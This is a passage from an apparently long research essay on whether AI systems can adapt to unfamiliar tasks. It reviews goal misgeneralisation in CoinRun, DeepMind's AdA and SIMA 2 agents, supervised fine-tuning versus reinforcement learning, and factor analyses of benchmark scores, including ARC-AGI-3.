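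Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a loss of skill. The agent had never needed to tell "get the coin" from "go right", because both earned the same reward. *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained on 100,000 such levels still picked up 59.13% of randomly placed coins, but a baseline agent picked up 55.50%, so the first agent probably got most of its coins because they happened to be in its path. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied the agent's internal state and suggests that the agent does not represent the coin at all.

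A small change in training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The 100,000 ordinary levels had varied almost everything except the coin's position, which was the feature that changed in the test.

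However, more variety in training does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so the result reflects an ambiguous goal more than a failure to adapt. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a player can test a guess about the goal by seeing whether the level ends.

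### Agents that practise adapting

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent, AdA, specifically to work out new tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task can have its own rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might both disappear when they touch, leaving a purple cube. The agent knows its goal but may not know the rules, and some of its experiments can destroy objects it needs.

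AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at the same task. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. Training rewards it across all the trials, so using an early trial to discover a rule can be worthwhile, just as it is worth trying the uncertain lever when many pulls remain. AdA's weights do not change during the test, so any improvement from one trial to the next must come from memory.

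AdA learned to solve human-written tasks it had never seen. The team reports that AdA adapted about as fast as trained human players. In the example they highlight, it explored, found a solution, and then gradually improved it.

The team reports that adaptation improved with a richer range of training tasks, a larger network and a longer memory, and when software picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability. The type of memory also mattered. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses its whole past into a fixed set of numbers, failed to adapt in this world. Two designs that could look back at stored moments from earlier trials succeeded, and a transformer did best.

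AdA is the clearest evidence that training can produce exploration and quick learning in a system that starts with neither. But the hand-written test tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks, and the agent was always given a description of its goal, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can adapt to new combinations of familiar kinds of objects and rules, but not that it can adapt to any environment.

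In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team tested an agent in games it had not practised. The agent is a Gemini language model trained further on recorded play from several commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. The test settings were *Minecraft*, the Viking survival game *ASKA*, and realistic scenes generated by another AI model. The team reports that the agent generalised well to these settings and came much closer to human performance than its predecessor.

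The two games test different kinds of transfer. Gemini's training data probably included a lot of text about *Minecraft*, so success there shows that a model can act on knowledge from text. Less would have been written about *ASKA*, which first went on sale in June 2024, but it shares activities such as gathering wood and building with the training games. In both games, the agent receives instructions in words.

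SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets it tasks, another scores its attempts, and the agent trains on the results. This could make it much better at the game, but success after this training is evidence about how quickly it learns, not about its zero-shot ability. A fair comparison with a person would have to count all the practice.

### What further training does to language models

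SIMA 2 learned much of its play by imitating examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning on two tasks, an arithmetic card game and navigating city streets. It then changed the rules for the test. For example, face cards that all counted as ten in training might have other values in the test.

Models trained by reinforcement learning kept their gains under new rules and when the images looked different, while models trained by imitation did well only under the rules they had practised. The paper's title overstates how separate the methods are, because reinforcement learning worked only after some imitation training had taught the model to give answers in a usable format.

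Other experiments show that imitation doesn't always lead to memorising. Lake and Baroni's network learned from correct answers but could still learn new languages. The models that imitated a Bayesian program's flight recommendations got better at recommending products in an online shop. In both cases, the examples showed how to respond to new evidence, and an answer right in one episode could be wrong in the next. What the examples teach may therefore matter as much as whether the model imitates or explores.

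Skill at mathematics does not reliably carry over to other subjects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models that were all strong at mathematics. Only some were also better at other kinds of reasoning and at ordinary tasks such as following instructions. The models came from different developers and differed in more than their mathematical training, so this is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment would provide. It still counts against the idea that practice in one demanding subject automatically produces a general ability to reason.

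Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts before training and in 90% afterwards. With 100 attempts, the original model would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once, so it could already solve the problem occasionally. If the original model never solved the problem in many thousands of attempts, the case for a new ability would be stronger.

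The distinction matters less in an unfamiliar environment than on an exam. A player who can try 100 complete plans and keep the best one may not need the extra training. But in ARC-AGI-3 each wasted move lowers the score, and in a factory a mistake can break something. In those settings, raising the chance of a good first attempt from 1% to 90% is a large practical gain, whatever its source.

### A matter of training or of design

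Across these experiments, variety in training helped mainly with the features that had varied.

| Experiment | Varied in training | Worked in the test | Failed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN with changing word meanings | Which word stands for which action | New uses of "jump" | Longer action sequences |
| Artificial languages | Rules with outputs of two to eight discs | New languages within that range | Repeating once or nine times |
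| Strings of letters | The letters | Familiar pairs of operations | New pairs and new lengths |
| CoinRun | Layout and obstacles | Avoiding obstacles | Going for a coin in a new place |

*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* offers an explanation for this. Training on many tasks gives a network something like a prior in Bayes' rule, a set of expectations about which tasks are likely. A network with good expectations needs little evidence to identify a new task. But if it has practised only repetitions of two to eight discs, its expectations may rule out nine, and a few examples won't correct them. Ghosh and colleagues' model of an agent in an unknown environment has the same limit, since it works only if the true environment is on the list of candidates.

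Training on varied tasks isn't enough to produce exploration either. AdA's training also made exploring worthwhile by giving the agent several trials at each task and a memory that lasted between trials.

The SCAN comparison is good evidence that much of the apparent gap comes from training, because the error rate on "jump" fell almost to zero while the model's design stayed the same. Design still matters, since AdA's training did not work with an ordinary recurrent network. The transformers that adapted well in these studies have no separate symbolic component, which counts against the strong claim that quick adaptation requires one.

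*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) disagrees, arguing that networks need internal symbolic representations to apply rules consistently. The erratic errors that Goodale and Mascarenhas found make this plausible for rules that must hold without exception. But those errors came from one small network with 1.4 million parameters and a narrow training range, so they do not show that the errors would persist with broader training.

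If developers did train models on thousands of invented puzzle games before ARC-AGI-3, these experiments suggest that the models would learn new games of that kind quickly, but do worse where a game changes something that was the same in every training game. Claude Opus 5's uneven results on the Witness puzzles would fit this pattern.

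## Whether test scores show a separate ability

Most training experiments use small systems, but researchers can study the large models that companies sell by comparing many models' test scores. If coping with novelty is a separate ability, some models should do much better or worse on unfamiliar tasks than expected from their scores on knowledge, coding and perception. If it isn't, one general level of ability should predict all of these scores.

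### A general factor and what it leaves over

When models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single number for each model, called the general factor, can summarise much of the data. In this invented example, the general level is a model's average on the three familiar tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Coding | Perception | General level | New puzzles | Expected on puzzles | Remainder |
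|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| B | 50 | 52 | 48 | 50 | 35 | 20 | +15 |
| C | 58 | 60 | 62 | 60 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| D | 72 | 69 | 69 | 70 | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| E | 79 | 81 | 80 | 80 | 55 | 50 | +5 |

The straight line that best fits the five models gives an expected puzzle score equal to the general level minus 30. The general level accounts for 71% of the variation in puzzle scores, and the remainder accounts for the other 29%.

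That remainder could be a separate ability, but it could also be luck or a quirk of one test. A second test of novelty would help to decide. If B also did unexpectedly well on new games, and C unexpectedly badly, the two tests would share something that the general level doesn't account for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the general requirement that tests of the same ability should agree with one another, and more closely than with tests of anything else.

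Researchers usually derive the general level from the scores themselves. Principal-component analysis finds the weighted sum of all the scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis is similar, but its factors account only for variation that tests share, and it treats the rest as specific to each test.

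The first principal component captures about 94% of the variation when all four tests in the table are weighted equally. Only one of the tests measures novelty, so even a general component this large can leave a sizeable share of that test's variation unexplained.

### Early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind and analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word, together accounted for 82% of the variation. Two pattern-matching tasks designed to measure fluid reasoning fell under the same factor as school mathematics, so the tasks closest to a test of novelty did not form a separate factor. But 29 models are very few for so many tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards.

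In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They expected four separate abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including fluid reasoning, but the data did not fit. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, and a weaker factor combined knowledge and reading. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 among people.

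This result is weaker evidence against a separate ability than it appears, because the fluid-reasoning tests contained little that was new. One was HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and the other two covered elementary mathematics. HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but only at 0.45 and 0.58 with the two mathematics tests, which supposedly measured the same ability as HellaSwag. Ilić and Gignac also included no spatial tests, and they acknowledged that the similarity among their tests may have inflated the general factor.

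*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined 77 models that had received only initial training. The first principal component of their test scores captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. The study then used simple tests to predict how well models would act as agents. A formula fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's score, and programming skill was the most important factor. AutumnBench scores also followed programming scores closely. This is the best early evidence against a separate ability for interactive tasks, although the agent tests, unlike ARC-AGI-3, were not designed to make outside knowledge useless.

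Ruan and colleagues also found that, within a family of models, the first component rose steadily with the computing power used in training, as the smaller components generally did. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that, on a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores on the first component rose clearly with computing power, while those on the second and third were almost flat. An ability outside the general component might therefore gain little from scale, but neither study had a component that measured novelty.

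### Analyses with newer models and tests

The models in those three studies are long out of date, and none of the studies included ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers newer models and a wider range of tests. The first component in its analysis captured only about half of the variation in scores. Balrog, a collection of games, had almost as much weight in this component as a test of graduate-level science, which suggests that skill at those games rises with general ability.

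The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and at the factory-building game *Factorio*, but relatively bad at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. If the component measured skill in unfamiliar environments, Balrog should have been heavily weighted alongside *Factorio*, but it was not. Anthropic's focus on agents that carry out long tasks is a simpler explanation.

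*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), the largest of the 2026 analyses, does include an ARC test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. They also looked for the five tests that best predict a model's other scores, and chose ARC-AGI-1, two tests of expert knowledge, a broader knowledge test and a programming competition. Predictions from these five tests were typically off by 3.9 percentage points.

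ARC-AGI-1 must add some information that the other four tests lack, or there would have been no reason to choose it. But a test of a wholly separate ability would not help to predict scores on ordinary tests, so the choice also implies that ARC-AGI-1 has much in common with them. A cheaper set of five without ARC-AGI-1 had an error of 4.6 points, but the two sets also differ in other tests, so the difference in error doesn't measure ARC-AGI-1's contribution. Only 23% of the possible scores were available, and the 90% figure comes from the complete parts of the table, which favour popular benchmarks over unusual ones.

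The general factor may have weakened since reasoning models arrived. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. A second component seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer accepts that this is too few to confirm a second factor. None of the four tests measured adaptation.

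*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) evaluates ten models on three tests that psychologists use on people, including interactive ones. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches cards by a hidden rule and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. In the second test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they know are empty. The third, Raven's matrices, shows a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing.

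Models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, so the tests as a group showed little sign of a separate ability. The exception was the picture version of Raven's matrices, which had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2.

A separate factor for abstract reasoning would produce this pattern, but the second figure comes from just six models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. The format of the tests also raises doubt, because models usually receive ARC-AGI-2 as digits. If both tests measured abstract reasoning, a text version of the matrices should have predicted ARC-AGI-2 scores at least as well as the picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues report that the picture version predicted them best.

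### How scores can hide or imitate a separate ability

Correlations depend on differences between models, and these almost vanish when a test is far too hard or too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relationship with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how steep the curve is. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. If the two models are instead five and four units below the difficulty, they score 0.7% and 1.8%. Their capabilities are still one unit apart, but on a small test the difference in their scores would be hard to tell from luck.

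In May 2026 the leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so their scores differed too little to reveal a separate factor. With added memory, the best models now score so close to 100% that the same problem arises. Standard-harness scores are more useful because they still vary widely.

The problem is worse for an ability that every model lacks. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a set of benchmarks can reveal a separate ability only if some benchmark tests it and the models differ on it. If all models were equally bad at coping with novelty, factor analysis would not detect this ability, even if the gap between models and people were very large.

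Progress over time can make unrelated abilities look like one. Suppose half the models in a sample date from 2023 and average 20% on each of two tests, while the other half date from 2026 and average 80%. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the two tests is still 0.90.

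Epoch AI compared models' rankings across benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same type and 0.68 between tests of different types. It warns that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test.

Models are also not independent of each other in the way people are. Most train on overlapping text from the web, developers copy each other's methods, and many open models are modified versions of the same original. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded most of them to reduce this duplication. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which distorts the sample further.

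A separate factor can also appear simply because a developer trains its models more for some tasks than for others. Ho and colleagues' formula, which gives each model a single capability score, underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a programming test but overestimated the scores of several Claude models on a test that uses images. They took this as weak evidence of what Anthropic trains its models to do.

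The harness, the software around the model, can produce the same kind of pattern. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed results on individual tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents fix faults in real software. The second component separated agents from before and after the start of 2025 almost perfectly. *BenchScope* attributes this to a change in how agents find their way around a codebase, which may owe as much to the harness as to the model. In interactive games, a harness that preserves the reasoning of one company's models but not another's could raise all of the first company's scores together, and this would appear as an ability in a factor analysis.

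### Measuring each ability directly

Another approach is to decide in advance which abilities matter and measure each one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rates how much each question requires of several general abilities, and what level of each ability a model can handle. For example, a question about a rare disease may require a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, while a grid puzzle requires the reverse. These levels do not depend on how other models scored, so adding newer models to the sample does not change them.

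Zhou and colleagues used the levels to train a program that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, and report that it worked well even for new tasks and benchmarks. If novelty caused many additional failures, those predictions should have been inaccurate. But the tasks were new to the program, not necessarily to the language models. A stricter test would compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks with the same demand levels. If models failed much more often on the unfamiliar ones, the scales would be missing something that affects performance.

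*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is also the source of Ilić and Gignac's four abilities. The paper compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas, including knowledge, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) equates the reasoning score with fluid ability and the knowledge score with crystallised ability.

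A profile that compares models with people, and not only with each other, can reveal a weakness that all models share. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, studies from 2024 and 2025 found a "jagged" profile, with strong knowledge and serious weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. Like lost history in ARC-AGI-3, this memory problem could be mistaken for poor adaptation.

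The total score can obscure such weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no long-term memory would lose only 10 points, although it could hardly count as generally intelligent. The separate scores are more informative than the total about the claimed gap. But scoring reasoning separately does not show that it develops separately in AI. The categories come from studies of people, and Ilić and Gignac could not reproduce four of them in language models.

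### A more decisive analysis

A better analysis would need many models from different developers, released within about a year of each other. Haznitrama and colleagues treat 100 models as the minimum for a valid factor analysis. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 with ten models, but only about 0.20 with 100. One team should run every model in the same harness, then repeat the interactive tests with added memory.

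The analysis would also need at least three tests of novelty from different designers, with most scores well away from 0% and 100%. ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, AutumnBench and the private Witness puzzles would be reasonable candidates. Researchers could use other tests to estimate each model's general level, then check whether models that beat the score predicted by that level on one novelty test also tend to do so on the other two. Claude Opus 5 gained a lot on ARC-AGI-3 and much less on Witness, which suggests that they may not, but that is only one model.

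Even a clear factor for novelty in test scores would not show whether AI needs a new mechanism. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives performance on every task, with a "contingent" one, where developers must work on each ability separately but choose to improve them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. In a contingent world, coping with novelty could be a separate ability that companies can still produce with enough of the right training data.

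Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that is absent from the training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. Only the companies that hold the training data can be sure which benchmarks qualify.
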